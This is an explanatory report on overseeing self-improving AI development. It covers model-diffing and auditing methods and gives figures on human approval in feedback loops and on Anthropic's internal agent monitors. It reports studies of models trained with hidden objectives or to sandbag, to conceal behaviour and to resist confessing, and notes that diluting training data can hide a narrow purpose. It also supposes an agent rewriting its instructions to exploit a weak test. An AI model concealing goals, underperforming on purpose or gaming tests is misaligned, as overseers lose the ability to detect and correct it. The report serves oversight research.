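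All these methods need people who understand the work, and relying on AI may make that understanding harder to acquire. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers used an unfamiliar programming library. Developers who had AI help understood the library less well and were not significantly faster on average.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding through "comprehension audits". An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a new training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. To pass, they would need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and a good grasp of the results. If they failed, development would stop on that piece of work until they could explain it.

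The audits would take staff away from other work, though sampling would limit the time lost. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check AI's work more carefully if they might have to explain it. They would not require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, since the AI industry often doesn't yet understand them.

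## What a change in a model's weights shows a human reviewer

A reviewer who has read every line of the training code still hasn't seen what the training did to the model. The nearest equivalent of a code diff is the *weight delta*, which comes from subtracting the old weights from the new ones:

Δθ = θ_new − θ_old

The change in a model's weights, called the delta, holds one number for each weight. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, so at 16 bits per number its delta takes up about 2.1 terabytes. A person reading one number a second without stopping would need about 33,000 years to finish.

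Reading the numbers in the delta wouldn't help much anyway, because no single number has a meaning that a person could write down. A model's ability to do something usually depends on a great many weights, and each weight takes part in many different calculations.

### What simple statistics reveal

Software can summarise a delta in minutes. One useful figure is the relative change in each layer,

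‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

where W is the layer's weights and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. This shows which layers moved and how far. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, cite earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly affects the layers nearest the output and leaves the weights remarkably close to where they started.

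A reviewer can also measure how simple the change is. Many developers fine-tune with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For one grid of weights W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two narrow grids, α sets the strength of the change, and r, the *rank*, is their width. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 8 its LoRA addition needs only about 65,500. A low rank limits how complicated the change can be, but it doesn't show what the change is for.

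Programs trained on many sets of weights can guess some things about a model, such as its accuracy, its training settings or the task it learned in fine-tuning, according to work cited in *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026). The paper's own experiments show that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. When Qwen3-14B was pruned at a rate of 0.5%, removing one set of weights raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 57.9% to 64.1%, while removing a different set lowered it to 55.4%.

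### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The most direct way to find out what changed is to ask both versions the same questions. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model turned each group into a general claim. An AI judge then tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

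One pair consisted of a Qwen model and a version of it trained on risky financial advice. The method correctly found that the new version gave harmful advice. This claim applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it identified the right model every time it applied. The method also found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

It failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never showed in the model's answers to these prompts. Rare behaviour causes the same problem. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of including at least one case.

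The method has the advantage of working on closed commercial models. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, an undocumented change in style.

### Comparing activations

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Minder and colleagues found that they can expose the subject of a model's fine-tuning even when the text has nothing to do with it. Their method has four steps:

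1. Run the old and new versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the old activations from the new ones for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all the samples, which cancels most of what is peculiar to each text.
4. Convert the average into related words. Also add an amplified copy of it to the new model's activations while the model answers unrelated requests.

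For a model that had learned to express a love of cats, the related words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about cat coffee.

An AI agent used such activation results to try to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights. With up to five exchanges with each pair of models, it identified the general purpose for 91% and gave a detailed description for 30%. For an agent without the activation results, the figures were 39% and 1%, even with 50 exchanges.

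These models were trained on unusually repetitive data, which seems to be why the traces were so clear. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for recognising roughly the right topic. Training a model for general conversation left few traces or none. Commercial post-training also covers many subjects, so the 91% is probably a poor guide to how well the method would work there. Somebody who wanted to hide a narrow purpose could also dilute the data, although in one small Llama model this also weakened the intended effect of the training.

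### Looking for features that only one model has

A *feature* is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something a person can name. A *crosscoder* is a network that learns one list of features for two models at once. For each feature, it learns a direction in model A's activations, d_A, and a direction in model B's, d_B. The ratio

‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models share and close to 1 for a feature that belongs only to A.

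Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because those help reconstruct both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the feature list for each model. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature they hadn't been looking for, which controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a sandwich recipe.

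Most of the features that seemed unique to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so people or other software had to sort through them. Some discoveries also depended on luck. In a comparison of Qwen and Llama models, all five versions of the crosscoder found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, but only two or three found narrower features on subjects such as Taiwan.

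*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating features that appear only in the new model as hypotheses. For example, the new model may not use a feature for confessing past faults, and the old model may also be able to confess them.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a comparison of this kind might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before its release, but nobody has tested that. They also report that Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally to track how the model came to recognise tests during training.

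### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get a written description of a weight change directly from the weights. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. They then trained a LoRA adapter on 4,660 of them. Adding the adapter to any fine-tuned version was meant to make the model name its topic without the code.

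On the other 100 versions of Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.38 for asking each version 20 ordinary questions. But an adapter trained to report the secret code got it wrong all 100 times, and the topic adapter was nearly useless on models that had learned news stories, where it scored 1.25.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, using about 600 fine-tuned versions with more varied behaviours. A harder test used 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which had hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had been trained not to confess them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

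The investigator had ten guesses per model, and a grader that had the correct answer gave credit if any guess matched it. A real reviewer would have ten guesses and no grader to identify a correct one. Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter often reports behaviours the model doesn't have, especially when the model has none of the kind the adapter was trained to report.

Chen, Lin and Shao tried to describe a wider range of changes, including individual facts. At least one of 100 attempts was right in 16% of cases for new behaviours and 2% for new facts.

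None of these tests involved a model known to have anywhere near a trillion weights.

| Method | What a reviewer needs | Largest model in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Permission to query both models | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size undisclosed) |
| Comparing activations | Both sets of weights | 32 billion weights |
| Crosscoder | Both sets of weights and a long training run | 20 billion weights |
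| Trained description | The new weights and hundreds of labelled examples | 70 billion weights |

Larger models may be better at describing themselves. Using Shenoy and colleagues' adapters, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights was 37.7% accurate on familiar kinds of behaviour, while one with 14 billion was 77.3% accurate. But a laboratory would have to make hundreds of fine-tuned copies of each new base model to train the adapter. Agents could do some of the other inspection work. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) argues that agents needn't be superhuman at reading weights to be useful, because much of the work is repetitive.

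### Why two pretraining runs are harder to compare

After fine-tuning, each weight usually has much the same function as before, so subtracting its old value from its new one is meaningful. Two pretraining runs normally start from different random weights, so weights in the same position may have different functions, and subtracting one from the other may not be meaningful.

The delta between two models can be large even when they behave identically. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers, but many of its weights have changed. A layer with 1,000 neurons has about 10^2,567 equivalent orderings. The same problem arises when subtracting one model's activations from another's or reusing one model's adapter on another.

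Comparing the models' answers still works, because it doesn't use the weights. Crosscoders can also work, because they learn a separate translation for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the translation by taking a direction that made Llama sycophantic and converting it for Qwen, where it had a similar effect. But when a feature seems exclusive to one model, the other may just represent the same idea differently.

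There is no complete list of the differences between two real models to check a crosscoder's results against. On artificial data with known differences, the modified crosscoder found more of them than the standard one but usually raised more false alarms. Crosscoders don't always do better on closely related models, though. In preliminary tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble separating a base model's features from those of its fine-tuned version.

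### Why reading the training data isn't enough

People can at least read training data, but data that looks harmless can still change a model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues named this effect *subliminal learning*. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues reproduced it by telling a "teacher" model to love an animal and then having it continue lists of random numbers. Software discarded any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

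In one setup, where the animal was the wolf, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. That share fell to about 20% when the test used different standing instructions from the training, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

Researchers disagree about how far subliminal learning extends. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student models must start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that they don't need to share starting weights, training text, size or design. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students picked up a backdoor and a tendency to hack, though the results depended heavily on the exact setup.

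Filtering training data by content doesn't stop a teacher model from passing its traits to student models. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on accurate paraphrases written by a teacher that loved dolphins. Their own preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that tracing a trait back to particular training examples isn't reliable either. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that blocks the transfer without harming performance, using data from a model with 7 billion weights.

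A model's weights can sometimes reveal traits that are hidden in the training data. Minder and colleagues' agent identified the student model that preferred cats without asking it any questions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified hidden traits from the student's LoRA update alone.

In other cases, a reviewer can see that the data is bad but may not foresee how widely it will affect the model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which is called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Secure code didn't cause it, and neither did insecure code presented as educational, so the framing of the examples mattered as well as the code.

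Kempf and colleagues' financial-advice model came from the same line of research. Activations helped here too, but not consistently. Minder and colleagues' agent spotted the bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six such models using only the activation results.

### Audits with a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for its hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Goel and colleagues point out that the teams couldn't compare the weights from before and after this training because, under the rules, they had no access to the original model.

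Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on a Llama version of this model. With the adapter, the model's answers described 16 of 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without it, but they never mentioned the aim of getting high scores from a reward model. A reviewer could have had a long list of the habits and still missed their cause.

Investigators did worse in another audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to *sandbag*, or do badly on purpose, and another tried to identify them. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods failed to do this reliably, including some that examined the models' internals. Their own adapter mentioned sandbagging in 33% of its responses on these models, compared with 15.8% on similar models that didn't sandbag. If one model in 100 sandbagged, a single such response would raise the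 probability that a given model was sandbagging from 1% to only about 2%.

### What a reviewer can claim today

Suppose a feedback loop fine-tunes a model and a reviewer has the versions from before and after. The reviewer can say exactly which weights changed and by how much, and can list how the two versions' outputs differed on a stated set of prompts. If the training data was narrow, the reviewer can probably also identify its subject. But the reviewer can't conclude from these findings that the model learned nothing else.

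A clean audit means little unless the reviewer also knows how often the audit misses something. Suppose one change in ten hides a harmful behaviour and an audit catches 59% of these without any false alarms. The chance that an approved change is harmful is then

(0.1 × 0.41) / (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9) = 4.4%

The audit has cut the risk by more than half. But if the loop produced a new version every five hours, as Cursor's does, more than one harmful version a week would still pass the audit.

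A reviewer would learn almost nothing from a list of changed weights for a newly pretrained flagship model. They could report how the model behaved in tests and which internal features deserve a closer look, but they would have to judge it largely as a new model.

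## Which loops could run without human approval

A company can require human approval at three points. An engineer may approve each change before software applies it. A manager may approve a whole training run or release, which can contain thousands of changes that nobody reviewed individually. Somebody also has to approve spending on things like chips, electricity or a contract with a factory. A loop can need one of these approvals without the others. For example, an agent with a budget of $10,000 might make hundreds of edits without approval but need approval to spend more.

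### How closed a loop is

Chen and colleagues sort improvement loops by who checks the changes. In a *human-in-the-loop* system, a person reviews each change. In a *human-on-the-loop* system, an automatic evaluator scores the changes, and people audit the results and control deployment. In a *closed loop*, the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes with no human review.

Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed study human-on-the-loop systems. Closed loops are rare, especially ones in which the system also rewrites its own evaluator. Some research has moved away from closed loops. Early systems often had a model criticise and revise its own answers with no outside check, while almost all the newer ones use an external signal, such as the result of running a program. Chen and colleagues think the change made the systems more reliable.

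An AI system's ability to run a loop without human approval is separate from its permission to do so. A coding agent may be able to install its own edits at a company that forbids it. Another company might let an agent set its own research goals even though the agent chooses them badly.

Removing people doesn't necessarily strengthen a loop. In Burtsev's model, χ is the share of AI's potential boost to research that survives the development process. He points out that an automated laboratory whose results keep failing their tests can have a lower χ than one where people check and use AI's work efficiently.

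### What people still do in each channel

Scaffold loops already run without human approval in research systems. In the *Self-Harness* experiment, people made all their choices before the loop started. An agent working on a company's live systems would also need someone to grant it permissions, such as access to a customer database.

The post-training loop could run without human approval where software can check the answers. Chen and colleagues find that models can train successfully on their own work in mathematics and programming, but less successfully where answers are hard to check. Customer service is one of the harder cases because no test can confirm that a whole conversation is correct.

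Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, nevertheless automated most of a post-training loop for customer service at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. They wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a cheaper in-house model with 31 billion weights. After some initial training on records from the existing system, the loop runs as follows:

1. The in-house model handles part of the live traffic.
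2. An outside frontier model inspects its conversations around the clock, and independent reviews confirm the failures.
3. The outside model works out whether each failure came from the in-house model or from something else, such as a faulty tool. The staff responsible for a faulty tool repair it.
4. If the in-house model was at fault, the outside model cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and writes a correction.
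5. The in-house model makes that decision again. A second copy of it, which can see the diagnosis and the correction, acts as the teacher, and training moves the first copy's answer towards the teacher's.
6. The new version takes a simulated test, and an automated inspection looks for faults in the resulting conversations. If its combined score at least matches the deployed version's, it goes on to a live comparison with GPT-5.4.
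7. A person approves the release.

The simulation records whether a refund went through, so the agent can't pass just by claiming it made one. After five rounds of training, the share of conversations with a failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it.

These are the company's own figures. The failures used for training also came from inspections, though of separate cases, so the model may partly have learned what inspectors look for. The rise in user satisfaction is some evidence against that. Accuracy in the simulation rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%.

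Automatic tests can catch some serious faults. When Jiang and colleagues tried a different training method on the same corrections, the model learned to hand customers over to a human immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Software could presumably also release any version that passed every test, so the final approval seems to be mainly a matter of permission. Repairs to tools are also a technical need. Staff also keep revising the agent's rules for business reasons unrelated to the loop.

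Pretraining needs somebody to allocate computing power. A run that uses 50,000 chips for 100 days, at $2 per chip per hour, costs $240 million. Software could start that run as easily as a five-minute experiment, but the chips couldn't serve customers or test other ideas for three months. The people responsible for the money will probably want to decide that themselves.

AI also can't yet do all the research that leads up to such a run. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of signs that this could soon change.

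A laboratory couldn't run the chip loop without human approval just by changing its own rules, because making chips also requires approval from outside the laboratory. The *Design Conductor* agent produced a factory-ready processor layout without human help, but a factory won't make a chip until a customer signs a contract. A new factory or data centre also needs land, permits and a power supply. AI can prepare the paperwork, but suppliers, banks and public authorities decide.

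### The price of approval

If the automated part of a cycle takes time w and approval takes time h, approval's share of the cycle is

h / (w + h)

The entries below apply this to several loops, using invented approval times. The 33-hour test comes from the earlier scaffold example, where it was needed to confirm a two-point gain, and the five-hour cycle is Cursor's.

| Loop | Automated work | Approval | Approval's share | Speedup without approval |
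|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold edit with a quick test | 1 hour | 8 hours | 89% | 9 times |
| Scaffold edit with a thorough test | 33 hours | 8 hours | 20% | 1.2 times |
| Retraining on live use | 5 hours | 24 hours | 83% | 5.8 times |
| Short pretraining run | 30 days | 14 days | 32% | 1.5 times |
| Long pretraining run | 100 days | 14 days | 12% | 1.1 times |

If approval only adds delay, it lowers Burtsev's limit on the growth of a head start by the fraction of the cycle that approval takes up. Two weeks of approval would therefore lower the limit by 12% for a 100-day run, and eight hours would lower it by 89% for a one-hour loop.

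Approval could slow the fast loop even more, because reviewers don't work around the clock. If each review takes eight hours, the one reviewer works five eight-hour days a week, and the machine does its hour of work overnight, the loop completes five cycles a week. Without approval it could complete 168. Hiring more reviewers would let the company run more loops side by side, but each change would still wait eight hours for review before the next could build on it.

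A company therefore has far more reason to drop approval for scaffold edits than for pretraining runs, and even more if a competitor has already done so. The reason to drop it for slower loops would also grow as AI sped them up. If a 100-day run shrank to 10 days, the same two weeks of approval would take up 58% of the cycle. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

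The time saved may still be worth little. Suppose a scaffold has only 20 useful edits to find. With reviewers working in shifts, the loop would find them in seven and a half days with approval and in less than one day without it. Approval would delay the full gain by about a week but wouldn't reduce it. The delay would matter more in a loop where each improvement made the next one larger.

### Cheaper forms of approval

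In batch review, people approve many changes together. If the machine makes 24 changes in 24 hours and a reviewer spends eight hours on the whole batch, approval takes 25% of the cycle, down from 89% when each change gets its own eight-hour review. The reviewer then has 20 minutes per change. That may be enough if the changes are similar, since the reviewer has to learn the surrounding code only once. But each later change may build on earlier ones that nobody has approved. The loop has then run 24 times before anyone could stop it, which makes the system human-on-the-loop rather than human-in-the-loop.

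Reviewing a random tenth of the changes would cut the average approval time to 48 minutes, or 44% of the cycle. It would also let through at least 90% of the harmful changes on average. A company could instead use software to select the riskiest changes for review, but the result would depend on how well the software identified them.

Rollback lets a company apply a change first and undo it later. It works well for a scaffold because engineers can restore the old files in minutes if someone notices the problem. Anthropic took four days to withdraw the instruction that made Claude Code's answers worse. A one-hour loop would complete 96 cycles in that time, and the engineers might have to discard every later edit that depended on the bad one. Rollback also can't recover data an agent has leaked, or remove a bad version's influence from models already trained on its output.

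Limiting what the loop may change seems more promising. A company could let an agent edit its instructions and tools freely, but require human review of any change that affects its evaluator, permissions, logs or spending limit. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside evaluator *bounded*, and they think the greatest safety risks come from closed loops that can also change how they judge improvement. Suppose one proposed change in 100 needs review, and the review takes eight hours. Review would then add an average of about five minutes per cycle, or 7% of the total time for a loop that otherwise takes an hour.

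Even with these limits, the remaining edits could cause harm. An agent that can rewrite only its instructions could tell itself to exploit a weak test, and it could use its existing permissions in ways nobody expected.

### Whether people should approve every change

Human approval can make a loop more productive as well as safer. In an earlier example, an automatic evaluator accepted 9 good changes and 18 bad ones, which left the model no better. A reviewer who caught two thirds of the bad changes without rejecting any good ones would slow the loop, but the model would improve by about 6%.

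A person reviewing a change may also notice a fault that no test covers, as some of GPT-4o's testers did. If nobody has to approve changes, people will notice such faults only if they happen to look. Regular approval also gives staff a reason to keep up with how the system works, which they will need to know if they have to repair it. Human approval matters more when a mistake can't be undone.

But requiring approval doesn't ensure that the reviewer understands the change. Reviewers who approve hundreds of harmless edits may stop reading them carefully. They also learn little from the numbers in a weight update, so requiring approval for each one might add a delay and give them almost no information. Reviewers who approve edits one at a time can also miss a gradual drift that would be obvious if they compared today's version with last month's.

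Reviewers' time is limited too, and eight hours spent on a minor wording change can't be used to check whether the evaluator still measures the right thing. It therefore makes more sense to require approval for every large training run and every change to evaluators, permissions and monitoring than for every change. Ordinary edits could go through automatic tests, with regular human checks of the whole system. This would be unsafe if the tests were poor or a single ordinary edit could do lasting harm, and the loop should then wait for human approval.

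### How much Claude does by itself

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index in September 2026, an attempt to measure how much of the company's own research people still direct. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

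Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5 an AI would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. This covers nearly the whole improvement cycle. Work would stay below AL5 if the AI failed at any step or if a rule required a person to deploy the result. A score of zero therefore can't show whether Claude is unable to finish the work alone or isn't allowed to.

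Anthropic reported all these figures itself, based on internal records that include Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

Software already approves most of what Anthropic's agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic says a monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything harmful or that the monitor missed some harmful actions.

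A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see roughly one transcript in every one to two million through this route. Staff see other work when they review code or supervise their own agents, but they can't be approving each action. The monitors are there to catch threats, so an agent running a pointless experiment would presumably get past them.

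METR's findings suggest that a loop can speed up a lot while people remain in control. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still ran the process and used AI mainly as an assistant. This fits Burtsev's point that strong feedback doesn't require full autonomy, although METR did not measure χ.

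METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but it cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks. Code review may still slow Anthropic's engineers, even if overall progress speeds up. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

Other researchers can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially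 sensitive and might help other companies speed up too.

### Rules for training and internal use

OpenAI has proposed that developers prepare a *safety case* before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nobody can test the finished model before training, so the case would have to rely on forecasts, results from smaller models and plans for containing and monitoring the new one. It would also need to state which results would stop the run. A two-week review would add little time to a 100-day run, and could add even less if it began while researchers were still preparing the run.

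A rule of this kind needs a way to decide which runs it covers. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), to inform shared safety standards. By OpenAI's measurements, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, bringing major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Developers could agree to review any run whose perplexity is expected to fall below a certain level.

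Those numbers come from OpenAI's own test data, so companies would first need a common test. Reviewers also can't use perplexity to work out what to prepare for. OpenAI acknowledges that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at each level. Companies might use a perplexity limit to decide when a review is due, but the review would still need other evidence.

Companies can also withdraw approval after training starts. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 for safety reasons. That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. KSL reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, which leaves most such decisions to the companies.

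Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include thresholds for AI that greatly speeds up research. Somebody has to decide when the company has crossed one. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey that METR considered weak evidence. METR also thought the report failed to account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

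Anthropic published another risk report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own view of where it stood.

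The dispute shows the weakness of letting a company decide for itself whether it may continue. The company has the best evidence, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents, but that role would not in itself let them stop a training run.

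CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, does require some reporting. Large developers must publish how they review risks when deciding whether to use a frontier model extensively inside the company, and they must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act doesn't require them to get the state's approval before they train a model or use it to develop the next one.
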